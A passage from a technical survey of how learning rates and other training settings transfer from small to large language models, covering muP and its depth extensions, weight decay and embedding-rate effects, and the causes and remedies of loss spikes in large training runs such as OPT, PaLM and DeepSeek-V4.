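Every entry moves by about the learning rate η. If the same input comes through again, the output has changed by

Δy_i = Σ_j ΔW_ij x_j ≈ −η sign(g_i) Σ_j |x_j| ≈ −0.8 η n sign(g_i).

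The 0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. The n contributions all have the same sign because the update was computed from x itself. Researchers call this alignment. If the contributions were unrelated, they would mostly cancel, and their total would grow only as √n.

At width 256 and a learning rate of 0.001, one training step changes each output by about 0.2. At width 4,096, the same learning rate changes it by 3.3, several times its original size. To keep the change at 0.2, the learning rate must fall 16-fold, to 0.0000625. In general, the learning rate of a hidden matrix must be inversely proportional to the network's width.

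Lowering the learning rate η for the whole network doesn't solve the problem, because it slows the embedding table too much. This table turns each token into a list of numbers by looking up one row, without summing across the width. Its entries therefore move by about η at any width, and a 16-fold cut makes them learn 16 times more slowly. With one global rate, engineers have to compromise between hidden layers that change too fast and embeddings that hardly change. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* that such a mismatch can stay hidden in small models and appear only above a certain width, which is risky for a developer that trains its largest model only once.

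### The muP rules

*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extended muP to Adam. In the table below, n is the width, and "constant" means the same at every width.

| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance, standard | constant | 1/n | 1/n |
| Initial variance, muP | constant | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Adam learning rate, standard | constant | constant | constant |
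| Adam learning rate, muP | constant | 1/n | 1/n |
| muP learning rate, width 256 to 4,096 | unchanged | 16 times lower | 16 times lower |

Input weights include the embedding table, and biases follow the same learning-rate rule as input weights. If a search at width 256 gives a best learning rate of 0.002, the model of width 4,096 keeps 0.002 for its embeddings and uses 0.000125 for its hidden and output matrices. The hidden learning rate falls sixteenfold, but the typical size of an initial hidden weight falls only fourfold, from 1/16 to 1/64, so each step is four times smaller relative to the weights it changes.

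The smaller initial output weights guard against another kind of alignment. Gradients reach the earlier layers through the output matrix, so training may push all n features in directions that match its initial entries. The n matching contributions then add up to √n, which grows with width, if the entries have size 1/√n, but only to about 1 if they have size 1/n.

muP also changes attention, the operation by which a transformer compares tokens. Standard transformers divide the product of two vectors of length d by √d, which is right if the vectors are unrelated. In training they become correlated and the product grows as d, so muP divides by d.

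### Tuning small models and training large ones

Yang and colleagues built a tuning method, μTransfer, on these rules. The developer writes the large model in muP, tunes a smaller version, and copies the settings to the large model.

Tensor Programs V tested μTransfer on a translation model with 40 million parameters. The same amount of compute allowed either five trials on the model itself or 64 on a version a quarter as wide, whose best settings were then copied to the full model. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median translation score was 35.33 with μTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The 25th percentile was 35.27 against 33.62, so the main benefit was fewer bad outcomes. Training diverged when settings were copied between the same two sizes in standard parametrisation.

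A larger test used BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The team tried 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter version, which took about as much compute as training the 350-million-parameter BERT-large once. With settings copied from the small model, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published set-up.

In the largest experiment, settings tuned on a model with 40 million parameters and width 256 were used to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and width 4,096. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well on benchmarks as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

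This is good evidence that the copied settings worked, but the size of the gain is unreliable. The rerun mistakenly used a different method of encoding token positions. The μTransfer run also kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, so the team switched it to 32-bit, while the rerun stayed at 16-bit. The team didn't try other learning rates at 6.7 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how close the copied rate was to the best one.

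A smaller experiment in the same paper may matter more for forecasting. The team trained 4-layer models of widths 256 to 32,768 with the same settings, and the wider models matched or beat the narrower ones throughout training, apart from one brief stretch. Forecasting from a ladder of model sizes needs this kind of regularity, but the team found that wider models could do worse in standard parametrisation.

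Yang and colleagues found that settings generally transferred only if the small model had a width of at least about 256, at least 4 layers and at least 5,000 training steps. They didn't expect settings that control overfitting, such as dropout, to transfer, because the best values also depend on the amount of data.

### Deeper networks

A rule for adjusting the learning rate to a network's width doesn't cover adding layers. In *Tensor Programs V*, the best learning rate transferred reasonably well across modest changes in depth, but the best size for the initial weights did not. In transformers that normalise after each block instead of before it, transfer across depth failed altogether.

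Depth causes trouble because a transformer adds up the outputs of its layers. Each block reads a running list of numbers, the residual stream h, and adds its own output F to it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + L^(−α) F_l(h_l).

Each block's output is multiplied by L^(−α), where L is the depth. A conventional transformer has no such scaling factor, which corresponds to α = 0. At the start of training, the blocks' outputs are unrelated, so their unscaled sum grows as √L, and α must be at least 0.5 to keep the residual stream stable. During training, updates to all the blocks reduce the same loss, so their changes add up in proportion to L. Each block should therefore contribute a change of about 1/L, which under AdamW requires a learning rate proportional to L^(α−1).

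Two values of α have had serious support. Greg Yang and three co-authors argued in 2023 for α = 0.5, known as depth-muP, although they thought no value would give true transfer. Blake Bordelon and colleagues favoured α = 1. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two and named its version of α = 1 CompleteP, which includes rules for biases, normalisation layers, weight decay and Adam's ε. Going from 2 layers to 128, depth-muP multiplies each block's output by 1/8 and divides the learning rate by 8, while CompleteP multiplies the output by 1/64 and leaves the learning rate unchanged.

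Dey and colleagues trained models with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. The best learning rate and initial weight size shifted with depth under standard parametrisation, muP and α = 0.5, and stayed stable only under CompleteP. When the team gave each model 20 tokens per parameter and a well-chosen batch size, the learning rate mattered much less, but CompleteP still had the lowest losses.

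They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, in two shapes.

| | Width 1,984, 32 layers | Width 832, 179 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with muP | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| Loss with α = 0.5 | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| Loss with CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 |
| Compute CompleteP saves over muP | 11.8% | 34.4% |

All these runs used settings tuned on 2-layer models, so the savings partly reflect how poorly muP settings transfer to deeper models. A developer who tuned muP on a 32-layer model would probably gain less from switching. The percentages also depend on a scaling law fitted to only three points, though those points span a 256-fold range of compute.

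At 1.5 billion parameters, networks trained with CompleteP stayed within 1% of the best loss down to a width of 12 times the depth, whereas those trained with muP did so only down to 39 times. This qualifies an earlier finding by Kaplan and colleagues that a network's shape hardly matters. Their comparisons used standard parametrisation, which handicaps deep models. Developers had settled on a width of about 100 times the depth.

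Dey and colleagues explain the advantage of α = 1 with a toy block that multiplies its input by two weights, w₂w₁h. Changing both weights alters the output by two linear terms, one for each weight, and a product term that contains both changes. The linear terms have size L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = 1/L, and the product term has size L^(−α) × L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2). The ratio of the product term to a linear term is therefore L^(α−1), which is the same at every depth if α is 1. If α is 0.5, the ratio falls eightfold between 2 and 128 layers, and a very deep network behaves almost as if each block were linear in its weights. Settings that suit a shallow network, where the product term matters, then no longer suit the deep one.

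The title *Don't be lazy* refers to this loss of nonlinearity. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the extreme form of lazy learning, in which an infinitely wide network's parameters barely move and its internal representations stay fixed. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that the argument about blocks is a heuristic. The measured transfer is better evidence for CompleteP.

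### Why transfer works

The derivation of muP explains why a wide network's outputs stay bounded over the first few steps, but it doesn't prove that the best learning rate for a whole run stays the same as width grows. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proved this for deep linear networks trained with plain gradient descent. A linear network only multiplies its input by a series of matrices, so its training loss after a fixed number of steps is a polynomial in the learning rate. Hayou showed that the best rate converges as the width goes to infinity, and expects the result to extend to nonlinear networks and other optimisers, though proving this would probably take different methods.

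Language models are a long way from those conditions, and experiments on them have challenged the standard explanation of muP. Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of transformers with four parametrisations and three optimisers. The models had 14 widths from 128 to 16,384, or 10 million to 26.8 billion parameters. With suitable rates for each type of layer, all four parametrisations allowed transfer under Adam. The best base rate scaled with width to the power −0.05 in standard parametrisation and −0.06 in muP, so a 16-fold increase in width lowered it by only about 15%. (The least stable of the four had an exponent of 0.26, mainly because of the ε term in Adam.)

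They also found that standard parametrisation did better than muP. These are the losses of their largest models under Adam, each at its best base rate.

| | Same rate for all layers | Separate rates by layer type | Separate rates with tuned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 |
| muP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |

According to Everett and colleagues, *Tensor Programs V* in effect compared muP in the last column with standard parametrisation in the first, and muP performs better in that comparison. When both receive the same treatment, standard parametrisation performs better, and its 15.3-billion-parameter model outperformed the largest muP model. Like muP, the rule they recommend keeps the embedding learning rate constant and scales the hidden and output rates as 1/n. It differs from muP mainly in the size of the initial output weights.

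muP makes those weights small because of the alignment it assumes between them and changes in the features. Everett and colleagues measured the overall alignment in each layer on a scale where 0.5 means none and 1 means complete. It varied throughout training. In muP's output layer it rose above 0.9 early on but was much lower for most of the run, and in the feed-forward layers it never exceeded 0.8. The theory's assumption therefore looks too cautious for most of training. But when the team set the rates as if there were no alignment, the best base rate fell roughly as n^(−0.6) in most parametrisations, although the losses of the tuned models were often slightly better. A rule can produce good models and still be poor for transfer.

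These experiments used only 8 layers, no weight decay and about 6.6 billion tokens per run, which is very little for a model with 26.8 billion parameters. Tests by Everett and colleagues suggest that the learning rate has to fall faster with width if the number of tokens also grows, so their exponents may not hold across a series of models each trained on a compute-optimal number of tokens.

### The embedding layer

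Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested which of muP's rules give it its advantage. Their version of standard parametrisation scales every layer's learning rate as 1/width. It differs from muP in the embedding layer's learning rate, the normalisation layers' learning rate, the initial output weights and the attention scaling. They trained all 16 combinations of these four choices at widths from 128 to 2,048, for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each.

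To compare them, Kalra and Barkeshli fitted the loss as a function of width n and ν, the logarithm of the learning rate:

L(ν, n) = L∞ + A n^(−a) + ½ C n^c (ν − ν∞ − B n^(−b))².

The first two terms give the loss at the best rate, and the last is the penalty for missing it. If a developer uses the limiting value ν∞ at every width, the penalty is proportional to n^(c−2b), while the excess loss is proportional to n^(−a). The ratio of the penalty to the excess loss therefore changes as n^κ, where κ = a − 2b + c. As the model grows, the penalty shrinks relative to the excess loss if κ is negative and grows relative to it if κ is positive.

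Standard parametrisation had a negative κ and almost the same limiting loss as muP, but its losses were erratic and fitted the formula about three times as badly. Keeping its embedding learning rate constant was enough to smooth the curves and make it match muP on all the measures. Lowering the embedding learning rate in muP made its curves erratic as well. The initial output weights made almost no difference, but changing only the attention scaling made κ strongly positive in either parametrisation.

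Training is especially sensitive to the embedding learning rate early on. When Kalra and Barkeshli lowered muP's embedding rate partway through a run, a loss gap of 0.1 to 0.2 nats remained at the end, and it was larger for earlier switches. It is still unclear why a slow embedding layer would make training unstable. Kalra and Barkeshli ran each configuration with only one random seed and tested models no larger than about a billion parameters. But their repaired standard parametrisation is close to the one that Everett and colleagues recommend, and two independent studies now suggest that muP's small initial output weights are unnecessary.

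### Weight decay after the first steps

Kosson and colleagues accept that muP works but argue that the assumption used to justify it holds only briefly, at the start of training. They trained LLaMA-style models of up to a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and measured how much each step changed a layer's outputs, relative to their size. This relative change equals the relative change in the weights multiplied by an alignment ratio. muP assumes that the ratio grows with the square root of the layer's width. In their runs it did so at first but soon fell to about 1 at every width.

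The main reason is the batch size. The derivation above used a single example, but a real update averages over many tokens, and the contributions from other tokens also change any given token's output. Each of these effects is weak, but there are many of them. If the tokens' gradients were unrelated, a batch of 1,048,576 tokens at width 2,048 would make the combined interference about 23 times as large as the token's own contribution, since √(1,048,576/2,048) ≈ 23. muP's assumption holds early in training because the gradients are strongly aligned, but they become less aligned later and interference dominates.

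Once the ratio is about 1, weights should change by the same percentage per step at every width, but muP makes the change smaller in wide models. Weight decay can cancel this difference. It shrinks the weights while updates enlarge them, and when the two balance, the relative change per step is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. When width increases from 256 to 4,096, muP cuts η 16-fold. This makes the relative change four times smaller if λ stays fixed, but raising λ 16-fold keeps the relative change the same. Raising λ in this way is called independent weight decay, and in the experiments it gave good transfer while a fixed λ did not.

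On this account, muP's lower learning rate mainly acts as extra warmup, protecting wide models until weight decay takes over. Kosson and colleagues tested the idea by removing muP's rate scaling and adding a warmup that rises exponentially. The best learning rate again transferred well, though training was less stable at high rates. Stretching the usual linear warmup to half the run didn't work.

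Kalra and Barkeshli object that their most stable set-ups transferred without any weight decay, and that decay couldn't fix the least stable ones. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kosson and colleagues varied the rates of the hidden and output matrices but never lowered the embedding rate with width, so they couldn't have seen the effect that Kalra and Barkeshli found. Kosson and colleagues also offer an explanation for transfer without decay, which is that the weights then grow roughly in proportion to the learning rate, so the relative size of the updates eventually stops depending on it.

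Neither account fully covers compute-optimal scaling, in which larger models also train for more steps. When Kalra and Barkeshli used 20 tokens per parameter, independent weight decay made transfer more fragile. They suspect that the product ηλ must also change with the length of training.

### Where muP fails in practice

Lingle tested whether common design choices break learning-rate transfer, using models with 4.7 million to 1.2 billion parameters and 33 billion tokens per run. The learning rate transferred under plain muP, and also with a different learning-rate schedule, several activation functions, and batches four times larger or smaller. In a test with models of up to 10 billion parameters and 190 billion tokens, Lingle again found that muP usually gave a near-optimal rate. However, the smaller experiments tried rates spaced a factor of four apart, so they can't detect modest shifts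 in the best rate.

Four changes made the smallest model's best rate wrong for larger ones:

- trainable scale factors in the normalisation layers, which also made the largest model slightly worse at its best rate;
- the conventional 1/√d attention scaling;
- weight decay with a fixed λ, which agrees with what Kosson and colleagues later found;
- Lion, an optimiser that uses only the signs of its updates.

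Some of these failures seem to come from noise in the smallest model rather than from the scaling rule. With Lion, the learning rate did transfer when Lingle averaged the small model's results over three seeds. The attention result was puzzling because d was 128 at every width, so the change only multiplied by a constant. Using three seeds restored transfer there too, but only in 32-bit arithmetic. Tuning a very small model takes little compute, but one noisy sweep can lead to the wrong learning rate for every larger model.

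### Hybrid models and other approaches

Several recent production models combine transformer blocks with state-space models (SSMs), which keep a fixed-size running summary instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. Some operations in these hybrids fall outside the theory behind muP. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained seven architectures, five of them hybrids, at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. In all seven, the best learning rate stayed the same across widths with ordinary muP and AdamW but changed with standard parametrisation. It also changed in every architecture containing an SSM when they used rules that other researchers had derived specifically for SSMs. With ordinary muP, the best rate also stayed the same from 4 to 32 layers.

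Those runs were short and went through a small dataset about seven times. The best learning rate was 1.0 for training loss but 0.1 for held-out loss, so the result partly reflects memorisation. Longer runs on models with up to 1.24 billion parameters are more convincing, because the transferred rate also gave the lowest held-out loss of the rates tested.

Seo and colleagues also cast doubt on a common debugging test for muP implementations, which checks whether activations stay the same size across widths after a few training steps. Every parametrisation they tested failed it on hybrids, including the one whose learning rate transferred. The team thinks Adam makes up for the imbalance by normalising each parameter's update separately.

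Another approach controls the size of the weights directly. Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026), in *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, pair matrices that a transformer applies in sequence and place a list of scale factors between them. After every step, they reset the rows or columns of both matrices to a fixed length and move the removed scale into that list, with an adjustment for feed-forward layers. The learning rate then depends only on the shape of each matrix. With their constants, a typical attention weight changes by roughly 2% per step at the peak learning rate, regardless of width. Kosson and colleagues found this kind of uniform relative change desirable after early training.

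Hou and colleagues chose the learning-rate constant once, on small image classifiers, and reused it without further tuning for language models with 120 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The method was competitive with conventional training that they had tuned separately at each size.

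## Loss spikes in large runs and how small models came to reproduce them, 2022 to 2026

A large run can become unstable even with a good learning rate. In 2022 Meta and Google each described a very large model whose loss jumped or diverged partway through training, and other teams had similar trouble with settings that had worked on smaller models. Such failures can't be predicted from small runs that train smoothly. Repairing the large run makes forecasts from the small ones even less reliable, because it no longer follows the same recipe.

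### OPT and PaLM

Meta trained OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model meant to match GPT-3, on 992 GPUs between November 2021 and January 2022, and its engineers released a 114-page logbook. The web page *OPT 175B* estimates that the job ran for only 52% to 59% of that time. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) attribute at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones to hardware failures. They don't say how many times the loss diverged, which was a separate problem.

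When the loss diverged, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and the optimiser's state) and resumed with a lower learning rate. Around a divergence, the last layer's activations tended to shoot up and the loss scale, a multiplier that keeps small gradients from vanishing in 16-bit arithmetic, to crash to zero. So the engineers chose checkpoints where the loss scale was still at least 1 and the activations shrank afterwards.

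Early in the run, Meta's team also tightened gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, by lowering that limit from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. The learning rate may have contributed to the instability. Its peak fell from 6 × 10^-4 for the smallest OPT model to 0.8 × 10^-4 at 66 billion parameters, then rose to 1.2 × 10^-4 for the largest. Small models did help the team choose training data, since they left out parts of the Pile that made gradients spike at 1.3 billion parameters.

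Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM had about 20 loss spikes during training, according to *COPUS* (2026). *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that gradient clipping did not prevent them. The engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. When they replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, the spikes did not recur, so a batch caused a spike only in combination with a particular state of the parameters or the optimiser.

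Skipping data is a weak remedy for loss spikes. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found that in small models, skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimiser state postponed the next spike by only a few steps. Masking the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the models then learned less well.

Small models can also have no spikes at all. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), which describes the MIST family of chemistry models, reports spikes from which training never recovered, under several orderings of the data. Models with fewer than 10 layers had none, so a scaling ladder made of shallow models would not have revealed the problem.

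### Making small models fail

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that small models develop some of the same faults as large ones if the learning rate is high enough. The Google DeepMind team trained GPT-2-style transformers, from a few million parameters to 4.8 billion, usually for 100,000 steps of about 131,000 tokens. They compared seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3, and summarised the results at each model size with a measure called learning-rate sensitivity:

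sensitivity = average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*].

Here ℓ(η) is the final validation loss at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training and ℓ* is the lowest final loss at any of the rates. Taking the minimum of ℓ(η) and ℓ₀ keeps a run that diverges from dominating the average. For Lingle's losses at the start of the previous section, which cover a somewhat narrower range of rates, the average gap from the lowest loss is 0.14 nats at width 128, 0.98 at width 512 and 2.80 at width 2,048.

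Wortsman and colleagues point out that low sensitivity to the learning rate has little practical value if a developer already knows the best rate. But it provides a margin of safety for a run that is too expensive to repeat.

### Attention logits

In a transformer's attention layers, each token has a query vector q and a key vector k of length d. The attention logit for tokens i and j is

z_ij = q_i · k_j / √d.

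The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, so the weights add up to 1. Two logits of 1 and 0 give weights of 73% and 27%. If training makes both logits ten times larger, the weights become 99.995% and 0.005%, and attention has collapsed onto a single token. The collapse is hard to undo because a small change in the logits changes the weights in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is either weight, and that product is now more than 4,000 times smaller.

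The attention logits can grow quickly because they depend on both the query weights and the key weights, so doubling both makes the logits four times as large. Wortsman and colleagues found that the queries and keys were getting longer rather than pointing in more similar directions, and they suspect that this quadratic dependence is why the logits grew.

The remedy is query-key normalisation, which researchers had proposed after attention logits grew too large in an image model with 22 billion parameters:

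z_ij = LN(q_i) · LN(k_j) / √d.

Layer normalisation (LN) subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A vector with d entries then has length √d, so no logit can exceed √d, which is about 11 when d is 128. Normalisation layers often include trained scale factors, which can raise this limit.

Without query-key normalisation, the learning rate at which training diverged fell as models grew. Adding it allowed a model with 1.2 billion parameters to train successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. Sensitivity to the learning rate still increased with model size, and faster with depth than with width. Longer warmup and independent weight decay both reduced this sensitivity. muP kept the best learning rate stable across model sizes but did not reduce sensitivity, and models trained with it at high learning rates still needed query-key normalisation.

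### Output logits

The last layer gives each token i in the vocabulary a logit y_i, and softmax converts these into probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(y_j).

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop all the logits from drifting together. In a 2.4-million-parameter model trained at a rate of 0.1, they became very negative towards the end of training and the loss diverged. The PaLM team had encountered the same fault and dealt with it by adding a penalty known as z-loss:

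total loss = prediction loss + 10^-4 (ln Z)².

The penalty is a negligible 0.0001 nats when ln Z is 1, but 1 nat when ln Z is −100. Wortsman and colleagues saw this instability at every size when they trained without weight decay, and z-loss fixed it. Weight decay also helped in their larger models.

Chen and colleagues, building on earlier work on Adam, explain how the drift arises. The gradient for token i's row of the output matrix is proportional to p_i − t_i, where p_i is the probability the model gives token i, and t_i is 1 if that token actually came next and 0 otherwise. The probabilities and the targets each sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero across the vocabulary, and plain gradient descent leaves the average row unchanged. Adam divides each row's gradient by its own recent size, which differs greatly between common and rare tokens, so the updates no longer cancel and the average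 row moves.

In exact arithmetic this drift would be harmless, but large logits lose accuracy in 16-bit formats. Chen and colleagues trained models with 404 million parameters on about 240 tokens per parameter. Two runs looked alike for most of training, but then the one with the higher learning rate got steadily worse and never recovered. A ladder of short runs wouldn't reveal this kind of fault. Z-loss prevented the decline, as did using gradient descent with momentum for the output layer only. The experiments used unusually high learning rates, and the team cautions that the results may not fully carry over to large models in normal use.

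The open-source project Marin had a similar problem at a low learning rate. Its 8-billion-parameter model had been unstable at a rate of 0.002 but trained with very few spikes at 0.001. The team initially left out z-loss for simplicity. Later, in a side experiment, they reduced the rate from 1.7 × 10^-4 to 1.7 × 10^-5 over about 100 billion tokens, and the training loss slowly rose. Resetting the optimiser and removing weight decay made no difference. After a second experiment had the same problem, they tracked the size of every layer's weights and found that those in the output layer were growing uncontrollably. Z-loss with a coefficient of 10^-4 solved the problem, and it is now Marin's default.

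### Adam's epsilon

AdamW divides each parameter's average gradient by √v + ε, where √v measures the gradient's recent size and ε is a constant, usually 10^-8, that is meant to be negligible beside it. Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients shrank as model size and learning rate increased, and at the largest values they tested, a typical gradient was about as large as ε. A steady gradient of 10^-8 produces an update half the proper size, and one of 10^-9 produces about 9% of it, so the affected layers almost stop learning.

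The gradients shrink because the numbers entering the final normalisation layer grow during training. That layer divides these numbers by their size, so it also divides the gradients flowing back through it.

Lowering ε to 10^-15 restores the updates to nearly full size. In a model with 4.8 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.3, this improved the loss and prevented the gradients from collapsing, while raising ε to 10^-6 made training diverge. An oversized ε could also leave a large run with a worse loss than forecast without any visible fault in its loss curve, unlike a spike.

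### Forecasting a failure

Wortsman and colleagues also asked whether small runs could be used to predict an instability before it appeared. They recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 steps and found that every run in which it exceeded 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve relating this maximum to model size. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross the threshold without query-key normalisation. They trained that model, and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

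This is a single successful prediction, at a learning rate far above normal for that size. The threshold also came from runs that had already failed, so a developer whose small runs were all stable wouldn't have known the threshold. To address this, the team forced the maximum logit in a 10-million-parameter model to chosen values. The loss got worse at around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

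These numbers don't apply to every model. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured attention logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished and useful model. The logits are this large because a few attention heads (parallel sets of queries and keys within a layer) consistently focus on one token. The trend across model sizes is probably more informative than any fixed limit.

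### Fast spikes

The faults that Wortsman's team reproduced mostly lead to slow divergence, but many spikes in large runs rise and recover within a few steps. The usual explanation for these spikes involves the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 2.2, the factor is −1.2, so each step lands on the opposite side of the minimum and 20% further away. Gradient descent is therefore stable only while λ stays below 2/η.

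*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates how such a spike can end, using a model with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The curvature varies along the valley of this loss. When training starts in a sharply curved part with η = 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and then the weights settle where the curvature is 2.01, just below the limit of 2.11.

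Adam can also cause spikes. While gradients are small, v, its running average of squared gradients, decays and the effective step grows. If the gradients then jump tenfold, v may rise too slowly to shrink the step in time. How quickly it rises depends on β₂, the weight the average gives to past gradients. On the next step, √v grows by only 5% with β₂ = 0.999, compared with 144% with β₂ = 0.95. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports seven spikes in a model with about 10 million parameters. Before each one, v had been decaying at almost exactly the rate set by β₂. A model with 187 million parameters also had several spikes with β₂ = 0.999, and lowering β₂ reduced the spiking.

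Chen and colleagues still got fast spikes with β₂ = 0.95, so a slow average can't account for all of them. The spikes occurred mostly in models whose normalisation layers had no trained scale factors, as in the first OLMo models. Adding these factors greatly reduced the spikes in all five pairs of otherwise identical runs.

### Remedies in recent large models

Query-key normalisation and z-loss are now common safeguards. Google's Gemma 3 normalises its queries and keys, and Marin's latest recipe performed substantially worse in tests without z-loss. Gemma 2 instead used a scaled tanh function to keep its output logits within fixed limits. Teams differ more in their choice of ε. DeepSeek set it to 10^-20 for the parts of its V4 models trained with AdamW, while Chen's team kept the usual 10^-8.

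Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, introduced QK-Clip to control attention logits, which tend to grow under the newer optimiser Muon. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes this growth as steady and often nearly linear. After an update, QK-Clip checks the largest logit S in each head and shrinks that head's query and key weights if S exceeds a threshold τ. Multiplying both by √(τ/S), for example, brings the largest logit back to τ. With Kimi K2's threshold of 100, a largest logit of 400 would halve both sets of weights.

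QK-Clip leaves the attention calculation unchanged, whereas query-key normalisation adds an operation to it. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that a driving model trained without loss spikes using QK-Clip with a threshold of 1,000. The model's largest attention logit was 995, compared with 5,125 under query-key normalisation. The higher figure presumably reflects trained scale factors, since normalised vectors alone couldn't produce a logit that large.

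Neither method addressed the loss spikes in DeepSeek's V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the spikes consistently accompanied extreme values in the expert layers and that routing seemed to make these values worse. Rolling back helped only temporarily.

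DeepSeek found two remedies that worked. The first limits two intermediate quantities that the experts multiply together, keeping one between −10 and 10 and capping the other at 10. The second, Anticipatory Routing, chooses experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters and uses the current ones for the rest of the calculation. It adds about 20% to training time, so the software switches it on only for a while after a spike. DeepSeek doesn't know why either remedy works.

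### Spikes that remain unexplained

Many teams still expect spikes and plan for them. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on a mixture-of-experts model with about 300 billion parameters, distinguishes narrow spikes, which pass within a few steps, from wide ones, which can reduce benchmark results to the level of guessing. The model's developers skipped the affected update and put its data into a later batch. They concluded that spikes are difficult to eliminate completely.

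*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models, provides the most detailed recent record, with spike counts for six models. A spike episode starts when the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times the usual fluctuation. A rollback here means returning to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one. The counts below include episodes in stretches of training that the team later discarded.

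| Parameters | Spike episodes | Episodes per 100,000 steps | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 67 | 11 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 226 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 509 | 46 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 105 | 10 | 13 |
| 36 billion (sparse) | 33 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion (sparse), phase 1 | 267 | 127 | 29 |
| 375 billion (sparse), phase 2 | 109 | 45 | 11 |

Size alone doesn't explain these numbers. The 7-billion-parameter model had nearly five times as many episodes as the 32-billion one, although both trained on the same batches in the same order. The larger model's learning rate was half as high, which may account for some of the difference. But the 3.7- and 36-billion-parameter models had the same batches and peak learning rate, and the smaller one had seven times as many episodes. This agrees with PaLM's evidence that the data alone does not cause spikes. The largest model had the most frequent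 spikes, even though its learning rate was lower than any of these four models'.

Frequent spikes didn't necessarily spoil the loss trend. After the team discarded the bad stretches and rescaled the curves, the four models from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters followed nearly the same path. The largest model's longest rollback, however, discarded 4,217 steps of training, or about 140 billion tokens.

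The timing of spikes may depend on the learning-rate schedule. In the institute's earlier model, described in *K2-V2* (2025), the rate declined throughout training, and the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. The newer models, except the smallest, were trained at a constant rate, and only 43% to 67% of their spikes came that early. The institute suspects that the constant rate explains the difference. It also checked whether the size of the gradients gives early warning of a spike, but found a clear rise only in the last ten steps before one, and that rise may already be part of the spike.

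One episode in the largest run complicates the lesson from PaLM, because a spike recurred almost every time training restarted from a nearby checkpoint but not after a longer replay. Around step 199,555, the loss rose from 0.9 to roughly 18, and the software restarted from its checkpoint at step 199,500. Of the next six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within a few steps of it. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but more spikes followed, and the software restarted over forty times from step 200,500 before engineers rewound further.

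None of the known mechanisms explains why the longer replay was safer. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists the cause of spikes in large runs as an open problem. The spikes may be brief overshoots like the one in the two-weight model, other crossings of the stability limit, or escapes from one valley of the loss into another.

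## Learning rate, batch size and weight decay in longer runs, 2018 to 2026

The rules for width and depth don't cover the length of a run, which changes at almost every step of a scaling ladder because a compute-optimal model with ten times the parameters also trains on about ten times the tokens. Many developers train small models for much longer than that, because small models are cheaper to run and training on more text improves them. The best batch size, learning rate and weight decay all depend on the token horizon, the total number of tokens planned for a run, and changing one of the three shifts the best values of the other two.

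### Gradient noise

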